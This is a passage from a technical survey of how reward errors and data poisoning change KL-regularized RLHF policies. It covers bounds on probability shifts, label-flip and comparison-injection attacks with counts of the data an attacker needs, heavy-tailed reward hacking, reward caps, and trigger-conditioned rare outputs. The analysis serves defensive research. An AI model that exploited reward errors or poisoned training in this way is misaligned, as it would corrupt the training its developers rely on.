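The proof uses log odds. The error moves the log odds of A up by δ/β, and the logistic function σ converts log odds into probability. The question is where a move of this fixed length raises the probability most. Sliding the start and end points together changes the gain at a rate equal to the slope of σ at the end minus its slope at the start. The slope is steepest at zero and falls off equally on both sides, so the two slopes match only when the move runs from −δ/2β to δ/2β. The largest rise therefore occurs at

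p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ/2β)),

where the poisoned mass is 1 − p. The rise is 1 − 2p, which equals tanh(δ/4β).

With δ/β = 1, the largest possible rise is 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%. With δ/β = 5 it is 85 points, from 7.6% to 92.4%, and with δ/β = 10 it is almost 99 points. The bound is most useful for small errors. If δ/β is 0.1, no region can gain more than 2.5 percentage points, whatever its clean mass. The bound is far too loose for rare regions. With δ/β = 1, a region with a clean mass of 10⁻⁶ gains less than two in a million.

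*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves a more general bound that covers uneven errors and any set of outputs. The bound uses the Hilbert metric, which defines the distance between two distributions as the largest log ratio of their probabilities minus the smallest. If the reward error has range D, the distance between the clean and poisoned policies is D/β. The probability of any event then differs between the two policies by at most tanh(D/(4β)), and some pairs of distributions reach this limit. The bound applies to the share of answers with any given property, such as mentioning a competitor, even if nobody knows which outputs the error affects.

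### The loss under the clean objective

A developer who trains on the corrupted reward gets a policy that scores below the optimum on the clean objective, which is the clean reward minus the KL penalty. The derivation of the tilt showed that a policy's shortfall on an objective is β times its divergence from that objective's optimum. The loss from poisoning is therefore

β · KL(poisoned policy, clean policy) = δp' − β · ln(1 − p + p · exp(δ/β)).

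The log ratio of poisoned to clean probability is δ/β − ln(1 − p + p · exp(δ/β)) in A and −ln(1 − p + p · exp(δ/β)) in B. Averaging this log ratio over the poisoned policy's outputs and multiplying by β gives the right-hand side.

In the running example with δ = 2 and β = 0.1, the first term is 2 × 0.957 = 1.913 and the second is 0.1 × ln(23.05) = 0.314, so the loss is about 1.60. About 0.96 of this is clean reward lost by recommending the bad product. The other 0.64 is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

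The loss never exceeds δp', because the logarithm in the formula is never negative. A large multiplier therefore causes little average loss if the region stays rare. Dandapanthula and colleagues write the loss as a weighted average of the error's variance under policies between the clean and poisoned ones, divided by 2β. The variance of a quantity with range D is at most D²/4, so the loss is also at most D²/(8β), which is a tighter limit for small errors. Halving a small error cuts this limit to a quarter.

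These figures measure harm only by the clean reward. If the clean reward for a dangerous answer is −1 when it should be −1,000, the formula understates the damage.

### The connection with differential privacy

Privacy researchers had already studied how much an exponential tilt can change when its scores change. Differential privacy limits what a computation's output can reveal about any one record in its data, such as one person's survey answers. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(ε). The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, is a standard way to achieve this. It scores each option based on the data and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of its score.

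*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL-penalized optimum generalizes this mechanism. The reward takes the place of the score, and the reference model supplies starting probabilities that need not be equal. The paper proves that if changing one record moves the reward of every output by at most Δ, a single output from the optimal policy is 2Δ/β-differentially private.

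The factor of two comes from the bound for uneven errors. One record might raise some rewards by Δ and lower others by Δ, so the range of the change is 2Δ and probabilities change by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β). If the record can only move rewards in one direction, the range is at most Δ and the bound becomes exp(Δ/β).

Dong and colleagues recommend describing the exponential mechanism by this range instead of by Δ. If changing a record shifts every option's score by the same amount, Δ can be large, but the range is zero and the probabilities don't change. Likewise, a reward error that is the same for every output to a prompt has zero range and doesn't change the probabilities of those outputs.

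Privacy researchers call the odds multiplier property "bounded range". A procedure has bounded range ε if changing one record multiplies the odds between any two outputs by at most exp(ε). Durfee and Rogers introduced the property in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019). A bounded range of ε implies ε-differential privacy, but ε-differential privacy guarantees only a bounded range of 2ε.

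The privacy guarantee limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning one record. Zhang and colleagues calculate ε for RLHF when each record is one person's choice between two answers and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the comparisons cover the features evenly, ε is proportional to d/(nβ), where n is the number of comparisons. With 10 features, 100,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 and a weight vector of length at most one, their formula can give an ε of about 0.017. Reversing one choice then raises the probability of any set of answers by at most about 1.7%.

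The guarantee weakens quickly as an attacker changes more records. Each change multiplies the probability by at most exp(ε), so k changes multiply it by at most exp(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this argument to show that an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records to make a target outcome τ times as likely. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, reversing 100 choices could raise a probability by a factor of at most 5.4. Reversing 1,000 choices, only 1% of the data, raises the limit to 19 million, which rules out very little. Multiplying a probability by 1,000 would take at least 412 reversed choices. These are worst-case limits for a simple reward model, and the actual effect may be much smaller.

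Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one output from the policy. If someone draws T outputs, the privacy limit becomes exp(Tε), because more samples reveal more about the policy and therefore about its training data. Repeated sampling matters less for poisoning, because each new answer to the same prompt still has probability p' of falling in A.

The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but Zhang and colleagues show how to adjust it for small departures. If training always gives every output between half and twice its probability at the optimum, the limit on how much a changed record can multiply a probability becomes four times as large.

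## Error size: what the reward error is measured against and what limits it

Because only reward differences between outputs to the same prompt matter, the error size δ is the error on the poisoned region, A, minus the error on its competitors, B. In the running example at β = 0.5, three errors of the same absolute size have these effects:

| Error | Reward of A | Reward of B | δ | Normalizer, Z | Probability of A | Change in the reference model's average reward |
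|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.014% | 0 |
| All outputs raised by 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 54.6 | 0.014% | +2 |
| Only A raised by 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.006 | 0.73% | +0.002 |
| Only B lowered by 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.73% | −1.998 |

Raising the reward of every output by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, while either raising A's reward or lowering B's leads to the same poisoned policy. Average reward is a poor warning sign because it changes by 2 when the error is harmless, but by only 0.002 when the error raises the reward of A, which is very rare.

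Lowering the competitors' reward has its full effect only if the error reaches nearly all of them. If the error lowers the reward by d on a share q of B, measured by clean probability, and leaves the rest unchanged, the odds of A grow by a factor of 1/(1 − q + q · exp(−d/β)), which is at most 1/(1 − q). If the error misses a tenth of B, the odds of A can grow at most tenfold, however large d is, because the unaffected outputs absorb most of the probability that the others lose.

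### From wrong comparisons to a reward error

When developers fit a reward to comparisons, errors enter through the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if ordinary outputs win a share w of their comparisons with A, the fitted reward gap is ln(w/(1 − w)). If someone flips a fraction f of these labels regardless of which output won, the share becomes

w' = (1 − f) · w + f · (1 − w),

and the error size is

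δ = ln(w/(1 − w)) − ln(w'/(1 − w')).

Suppose ordinary outputs truly win 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the fitted win rate to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% and the gap to 1.21, so δ is about 1.74. If an attacker flips the same number of labels but chooses only comparisons that the ordinary output won, the fitted win rate falls to 75% and δ rises to 1.85.

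| True win rate of ordinary outputs | δ, 1% flipped | δ, 5% flipped | δ, 20% flipped | δ, 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 2.94 |
| 99.9% | 2.41 | 3.98 | 5.52 | 6.91 |

Contrary labels shrink the reward gap most when judgements are nearly unanimous. A win rate of 99.9% implies a gap of 6.9, and a few such labels are enough to remove much of it. Flipping half the labels removes the gap, and flipping more than half reverses it.

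A large δ does not always make the bad output, A, common. At β = 0.1, an error of 1.74 multiplies the odds of A by about 35 million. But if A has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and a clean reward 2.94 below the alternatives, its probability only rises from 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary outputs still have a higher reward than A under the corrupted labels, so A remains far rarer than under the reference model.

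These calculations assume many comparisons between A and B and a reward model that can score A separately. They also assume the flips affect only those comparisons. Flipping 20% of all labels at random would also shrink the gaps between ordinary outputs.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study attackers who flip preference labels to steer a model trained with DPO. They consider simple policies in which the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of known features, up to normalization. Flipping a comparison then changes its contribution to the training gradient by β times the difference between the two outputs' features, whatever the current weights. Developers can therefore calculate the potential influence of every comparison before training. If they expect at most K flips, they can discard the K most influential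 comparisons without knowing which labels are false. This also discards honest data, and Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining distortion that includes a separate term for that loss.

### How much poisoned data a target policy requires

To impose a target policy π, the reward must equal β · ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so the required reward differences are proportional to β. The average of the first term over the target policy's outputs is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

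The same product appears in a result by Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They consider an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to bring the trained policy close to a target. For RLHF with a KL penalty, they prove an upper limit on how many added comparisons the attacker needs. One term in it is proportional to

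β² · (KL(target, π_ref) − ε)²,

where ε is the divergence from the target that the attacker will tolerate. With everything else fixed, doubling β quadruples this term. Another term grows with the size of the existing dataset.

This result gives a sufficient number of comparisons for the attack, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum. It grows with the squared distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, but the formula subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so the bound is uninformative when the clean dataset is large. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. Their analysis assumes linear rewards. It also gives the attacker full knowledge of the training setup and great freedom in choosing comparisons, which few real attackers would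 have.

### When errors have no upper limit

Bounds on the effect of a reward error are useful only if the error itself has a limit. Theoretical work often assumes one. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its guarantees depend on the largest error that the best available reward function makes on any prompt and output. A learned reward model may not satisfy such an assumption, because its last layer can return any number and a low average error on test data does not limit the largest error elsewhere.

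*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards without such a limit. There, the corrupted reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The results depend on how quickly large values become rare among the reference model's outputs. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at), as 1/t³ does. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normally distributed quantity is.

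"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The reference model then produces rewards above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such rewards once in 100 outputs raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003.

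If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model must have nearly the same average V, so almost all the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In the tilt formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average V grows without limit as β approaches zero. An optimal policy exists at every β only if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are.

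They also simulated drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward, for N up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose at first and later declined, usually starting at an N of about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, V never rose much above zero.

### When the error depends on quality

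The result about KL divergence and heavy tails holds whether or not X and V are independent, but the favourable result for light tails requires independence. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate that condition, and they give a counterexample. V has a standard normal distribution, and the error X is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. As the reward threshold rises, the average V of outputs above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass, but V stops improving with either limit.

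*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) independently proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which further optimization does harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, removed the independence assumption in two cases. When V and X are jointly normal, the average V above a high reward threshold changes, per unit of threshold, by

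(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 · Cov(V, X)).

The true value V provably keeps rising with the reward if its variance exceeds that of the error X. If Var(V) = 4, Var(X) = 1 and the covariance is 0, V rises by 0.8 for each unit of reward. If the error varies more than V, V can fall as the reward rises. For example, with Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, V falls by 0.25 for each unit of reward, even though V and X both have light tails.

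In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when V is low. As the threshold rises, V falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With independent errors, however, heavier tails make the problem worse. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which outputs have the errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

### The tails of real reward models

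Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B were approximately normally distributed across 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, but their distribution across random tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues measured rewards rather than errors, but light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors.

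They also used an automated search to look for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the Llama model was near −1,340, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the Llama model would have a divergence of

0.01 × (ln(0.01) + 1,340) ≈ 13.35,

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be about 50 times the gain. The sequence could become common at the optimum only if β were below about 0.002.

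Samples of this size provide little information about the part of the distribution that the tilt favours. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the tilt at β = 0.1 raises their average by 10 standard deviations, but the highest of 16,000 samples is usually only about 4 standard deviations above the original mean. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z in this case would require about 10⁴⁰ samples.

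More recent measurements by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, fit this concern. They agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in one such model, with a KL penalty at β = 1, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. The target reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Penalties that are stricter than KL on large probability ratios reduced both effects. These results show that ordinary samples can miss large errors that training exposes. They don't prove that the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, because the heavier tail appeared in the trained policy's outputs.

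Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the sizes of rewards matter as well as their order. They raised the magnitude of each reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign, which leaves every ranking unchanged. At the eighth power, rewards of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. The model trained on these exaggerated rewards with a KL penalty first improved and then deteriorated sharply, as scored by a stronger reward model.

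Kwa and colleagues produced a more extreme failure with an artificial reward error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted β to target a fixed KL divergence, but the model still filled its answers with "the", and its reward exceeded a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

### Clipping and sigmoid rewards

Clipping sets rewards above a ceiling to the ceiling and rewards below a floor to the floor. If the clipped rewards span a range R, the odds of A under the poisoned model are at most exp(R/β) times its odds under the reference model. The error size δ can be as large as 2R, since a corrupted reward might swap the rewards of the best and worst outputs, but the exp(R/β) limit still holds.

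The reward range must be small compared with β to give much protection. At β = 0.1, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 still allows a region's odds to grow by a factor of exp(20), about 485 million. To keep a region with a reference mass of 0.001 below 1% probability, the range must be at most 0.23. The same limit applies to good answers, so training could favour the best answer over the worst by at most a factor of ten relative to the reference model.

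Clipping also removes all differences between rewards above the ceiling or below the floor. In Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system, clipped rewards would hide the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one, so clipping would itself introduce an error into the reward.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several reward caps while training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced reward hacking, but clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not. After one epoch, the model trained with this clipping had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.0% against its starting point on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 0.1% for the model trained with no cap. One likely reason is that the ceiling rises with the running mean as the policy finds higher rewards.

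Fu and colleagues' method replaces the reward with σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of an answer from the reference model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The method won 70.8% of the comparisons. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0%, and a log-sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one, won 47.6%. They attribute part of the benefit to more stable training of PPO's critic, the network that predicts future rewards, so these results don't isolate how capping the reward changes the optimum.

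In the running example with the larger error, A scores 1 and ordinary answers score 0. With r₀ = 0, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.5, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.23. At β = 0.1, the poisoned mass falls from 96% to 1.0%. Much of this protection comes from rescaling. The sigmoid's slope at zero is one quarter, so for small reward differences it has the same effect as multiplying β by four. It also shrinks true differences, so the clean mass rises from 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁴.

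The sigmoid caps large rewards. However high A scores, its reward can exceed that of an answer scoring r₀ by at most 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies A's odds against that answer by at most exp(5), or about 148, relative to the reference model. But the sigmoid also removes most of the difference between high-scoring answers. Answers that score 5 and 8 above r₀ receive rewards of 0.993 and 0.9997, so the optimum raises the odds of the better one over the other by a factor of only 1.07.

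### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile under the reference model, which is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that beats 90% of them receives 0.9. If the original scores have no ties, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the normalizer has an exact formula:

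Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Suppose the corrupted reward ranks all of A above everything else. A then occupies the quantiles from 1 − m to 1, where m is its reference mass, and its total weight is

∫ from 1 − m to 1 of exp(t/β) dt = β · exp(1/β) · (1 − exp(−m/β)).

Dividing by Z gives

p' = (1 − exp(−m/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β)) ≈ 1 − exp(−m/β).

The approximation is accurate when β is small. For m = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the poisoned mass is about 1%, however large the original error. When m is much smaller than β, the poisoned mass is close to m/β, so the region's probability grows by a factor of about 1/β. If the reward were only required to lie between 0 and 1, the probability could grow by a factor of nearly exp(1/β), or 22,000 at β = 0.1. Quantiles prevent this because the ordinary answers ranked just below A always get nearly the same reward.

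The odds multiplier is still exp(δ/β). If the clean reward ranked all of A at the bottom, moving A to the top would raise its quantiles by 1 − m and lower those outside A by m. The error size δ is then 1, so the odds grow by a factor of exp(1/β). Quantiles also prevent the clean mass from being extremely small, which limits the final probability.

With m = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the caps compare as follows:

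| Reward used in training | Poisoned mass if A's corrupted score is 1 above the others | Poisoned mass if it is 10 above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | over 99.99% |
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | 96% | 96% |
| Sigmoid, with r₀ = 0 | 1.0% | 13% |
| Quantile | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first three rows apply when all ordinary answers score 0, and the quantile row applies when tiny differences in score rank them. A rare but excellent answer with the same scores as the poisoned one would get the same probabilities, so each cap limits useful learning as much as it limits poisoning.

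Quantiles protect less as β falls. At β = 0.003, which Matrenok and colleagues used in some experiments, the same region would reach 28%. They describe the optimum as similar to drawing 1/β + 1 answers and keeping the best. At β = 0.1 that means 11 draws, which include at least one answer from A about 1.1% of the time.

Quantiles discard the size of every reward difference. If all the reference model's answers to a prompt are almost equally good, quantiles spread their trivial differences across the range from 0 to 1. Answers better than anything the reference model produces all receive 1. When answers tie, the formula for Z no longer applies and the signal can become very weak. For example, if only 1% of answers pass a pass-or-fail test, wrong answers receive 0.99 and right ones 1. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds of a right answer by only 11%.

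Developers must also estimate the quantiles from samples. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. Even with 20, developers cannot distinguish the top 0.1% from the top few percent. More reference answers helped when Matrenok and colleagues trained on the reference model's own answers, but one to three were enough when they trained on better answers from another model.

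In tests without poisoning, quantile rewards gave good results despite the lost information. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with quantile rewards passed 32.7% of tests on LeetCode programming problems, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for a method that used the original reward differences.

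## Reference mass: how likely the affected outputs were before training

With β = 0.1, an error of 2 makes the trained model usually give the bad recommendation in the running example, even though the reference model gives it only once in a thousand answers. If the reference model gave it once in a million answers, the same error would raise it to only 2.2% of the trained model's answers. The starting probability affects the outcome only through its logarithm, so a slightly larger error makes up for a much lower starting probability.

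### Reference mass, clean mass and poisoned mass

The reference mass, m, is the probability of the poisoned region, A, before reward training. The clean mass, p, is the probability of A at the optimum for the clean reward, and the poisoned mass, p', is the probability of A at the optimum for the corrupted reward. In the running example with β = 0.1 and an error of 0.5, m is 0.001, p is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and p' is 6.7 × 10⁻⁶.

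The odds multiplier exp(δ/β), which is 148 here, applies to p, not to m. Applying it to m would give a poisoned mass of 13%, about 19,000 times too high.

Developers can estimate m and p' by sampling from the model before and after training. They rarely observe p, because that would take a separate training run with the clean reward. Comparing the model before and after training can therefore mislead them. In this example, training makes the bad recommendation about 150 times rarer, which looks like success, but it is still about 150 times more common than it would have been without the error.

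To derive p from m, we add up the tilted weights in each region. The result is

p / (1 − p) = [m / (1 − m)] · E_A[exp(r/β)] / E_B[exp(r/β)],

where E_A and E_B are averages over the reference model's outputs in A and in B. If the clean reward is a constant r_A throughout A and a constant r_B throughout B, this becomes

p / (1 − p) = [m / (1 − m)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

In the running example, the last factor is exp(−10), or about 1/22,000, so p is far below m. For a region of good outputs, the factor is above one and p exceeds m. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for correct answers with a reward of 1 and wrong answers with a reward of 0. In its example, correct answers have a reference mass of 10% and reach 50% when 1/β equals ln(9), or about 2.2.

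In the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, m was 3.1%, p about 0.06% and p' 37.7%.

### The soft value of a region

The effect of an error depends on how good the outputs in a region are and on how likely they are. The soft value combines the two:

V_A = β · ln Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over the outputs in A and r is the clean reward. V_B is the same quantity for B. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, a 2017 paper on control tasks, defines the value of a situation by a similar formula, without the reference probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) calls the value "soft" because it approaches an ordinary maximum as the temperature, which corresponds to β, falls to zero. In the language of physics, *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) calls the normalizer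 Z a partition function. V_A is then minus the free energy of the region.

The soft value V_A is also the highest clean score, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can achieve by producing only outputs in A. The proof is the same as for the full optimum, with every sum restricted to A. In the running example, a policy that always gives the bad recommendation gets a reward of −1 and has a KL divergence of at least ln(1,000), or 6.91. At β = 0.1, its best score is −1 − 0.69 = −1.69, which is V_A. A policy that never gives the bad recommendation can score at most −0.0001, which is V_B.

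A uniform error of δ multiplies every weight in A by exp(δ/β). The weights in A then add up to exp((V_A + δ)/β), while those in B still add up to exp(V_B/β). Dividing one total by the other gives the poisoned odds:

p' / (1 − p') = exp((V_A + δ − V_B)/β).

### The threshold error

The two regions are equally likely when the exponent is zero. This happens at the threshold error,

δ* = V_B − V_A.

At this point the best policy confined to A and the best policy confined to B score the same under the corrupted reward. The threshold also equals β · ln((1 − p)/p), so it rises as the clean mass shrinks.

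With constant rewards in each region,

δ* = (r_B − r_A) + β · ln((1 − m)/m).

In the running example at β = 0.1, the threshold is 1 + 0.1 × ln(999), or about 1.69. The first 1.00 of error cancels the clean reward's penalty and returns the bad recommendation to its reference mass of 0.001. The other 0.69 raises that mass to one half. An error of 2 exceeds the threshold by about 0.31, so the odds are exp(3.09), or about 22 to 1, and the poisoned mass is 96%.

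Dandapanthula and colleagues use the same condition in a simplified model of reward hacking. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a corrupted reward of γ, while the one good output has a reward of 0 in both cases. One of the assumptions they make so that the reward error matters is that γ is at least β · ln((1 − m)/m). Since δ is 1 + γ, the error is then at or above its threshold.

For two single outputs, the threshold formula reduces to the crossover that GX-Chen and colleagues found between a common output and a rarer one with a higher reward. They also gave rare good answers a bonus to balance them with a common one, which amounts to deliberately adding a threshold error.

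The poisoned mass rises from 1% to 99% as the error grows by about 9.2β, or 0.92 at β = 0.1. The table shows results for the running example and two rarer versions of the same bad recommendation.

| Reference mass, m | Clean mass, p | Error that gives p' = 1% | Threshold error, δ* | Error that gives p' = 99% | Poisoned mass at δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.23 | 1.69 | 2.15 | 96% |
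| 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.92 | 2.38 | 2.84 | 2.2% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.30 | 3.76 | 4.22 | 0.0000022% |

When the reference mass of a rare region falls tenfold, the threshold rises by only β · ln(10), or about 2.3β. At β = 0.1 the rise is 0.23, the same as if the region's clean reward were 0.23 lower. From the first row to the last, the reference mass falls by a factor of a billion, but the threshold only slightly more than doubles. With an error of 4, even a recommendation that the reference model gives once in a trillion tries would make up 91% of answers.

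Because of the logarithm, a developer can also estimate the threshold roughly without knowing m precisely. An error of a factor of two in m changes the threshold by only 0.07.

One half is a convenient threshold, but much smaller shares can be unacceptable. To reach a share s, the error must be δ* + β · ln(s/(1 − s)). In the running example, an error of 0.31 is enough to give the bad recommendation a probability of one in a million.

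These figures assume that the reference model stays the same throughout training. Some developers periodically replace it with the partly trained model, as in ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the poisoned mass from one round becomes the reference mass for the next. With m = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 2, the probability of the bad recommendation rises to 2.2% in the first round and 99.8% in the second.

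### When the region contains better and worse outputs

If the clean reward varies within A, the best outputs can determine the region's soft value even when they are rare. Suppose 1% of the reference model's bad recommendations come with an honest warning, and these have a clean reward of 0 instead of −1. The average clean reward in A is then −0.99. At β = 0.1, putting this average into the formula for constant rewards gives a threshold of 1.68, but the true threshold is 1.15.

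Even with this lower threshold, the recommendation without a warning can never exceed about 0.45% of all answers, however large the uniform error. This is because such an error leaves the proportions within A unchanged, and under the clean policy more than 99.5% of A's probability belongs to answers with the warning. If the reward overrated only the versions without a warning, their threshold would be about 1.69, as before. Developers therefore need to know whether the reward overrates every mention of the product or only the misleading ones.

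### Many wordings of one answer

A harmful answer usually has many possible wordings, and their probabilities add up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely wordings, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and the error of 2 affects all of them. Someone who considered only one wording would calculate a threshold of 2.38, see that the error is below it, and conclude that the harmful answer would stay rare. But the 1,000 wordings together have a reference mass of 0.001 and reach 96% of answers, although each makes up only about 0.1%.

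Including near-copies of a text can greatly increase the total probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, an open language model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens of the novel. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, but all continuations within five token edits of it had a total probability of at least 71.6%.

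The reference mass depends on how probable each wording is, as well as on how many wordings there are. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts differ from a given 50-token text in at most two tokens. Most of these texts are nonsense and have almost no probability.

Correcting the reward for most wordings of the bad recommendation can still leave much of the poisoned mass. In the running example with an error of 2, correcting the reward for wordings that hold 90% of the bad recommendation's reference mass reduces the poisoned mass from 96% to 69%. Correcting it for 99% leaves 18%, and correcting it for 99.9% leaves 2.2%. Each step raises the threshold by another 0.23.

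Researchers who study how training changes a model also group outputs, because a long output almost never recurs exactly. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group solutions to a problem into "strategies" according to whether training on one solution makes the others more likely. In tests on mathematics problems, these groups largely matched methods that a person would recognize. Huang, Xu and Li also prove that if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough compared with β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy.

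Their theorem does not give the size of the gap, but the odds formula does. If the best strategy has reference mass m, a gap of

β · [ln((1 − m)/m) + ln(s/(1 − s))]

guarantees it a share of at least s. For m = 0.001, s = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the gap is 1.15. The guarantee holds however many other strategies there are, and it applies equally to a strategy that is best only because of a reward error.

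### Regions that are common only after a trigger

A region can be rare on average but common for certain prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains a trigger. The reference model gives the bad recommendation half the time after the trigger and once in a billion answers otherwise. The optimum is separate for each prompt, so the threshold for prompts with the trigger is 1, not the 2.45 calculated from the average reference mass of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 1.5 raises the bad recommendation to 99.3% of answers after the trigger but leaves it extremely rare elsewhere.

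Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study an extreme version of this situation. They had small language models always choose the most likely next token, so each input determined the output. They looked for tokens that the models chose for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Such a token has a tiny probability averaged over all inputs, but a probability of one on the few inputs that produce it.

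The average reference mass can also change with the prompts, even if the model stays the same. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that attackers may seek out the inputs that cause a failure, and that very wide use can make even a rare failure almost certain to occur somewhere. An average measured on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the average on another.

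The opening of the answer can also be the trigger. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that when a model without alignment training was given a short opening in the style of an aligned assistant, its continuations became much less varied. A region of outputs may therefore be rare mainly because its usual opening is rare.

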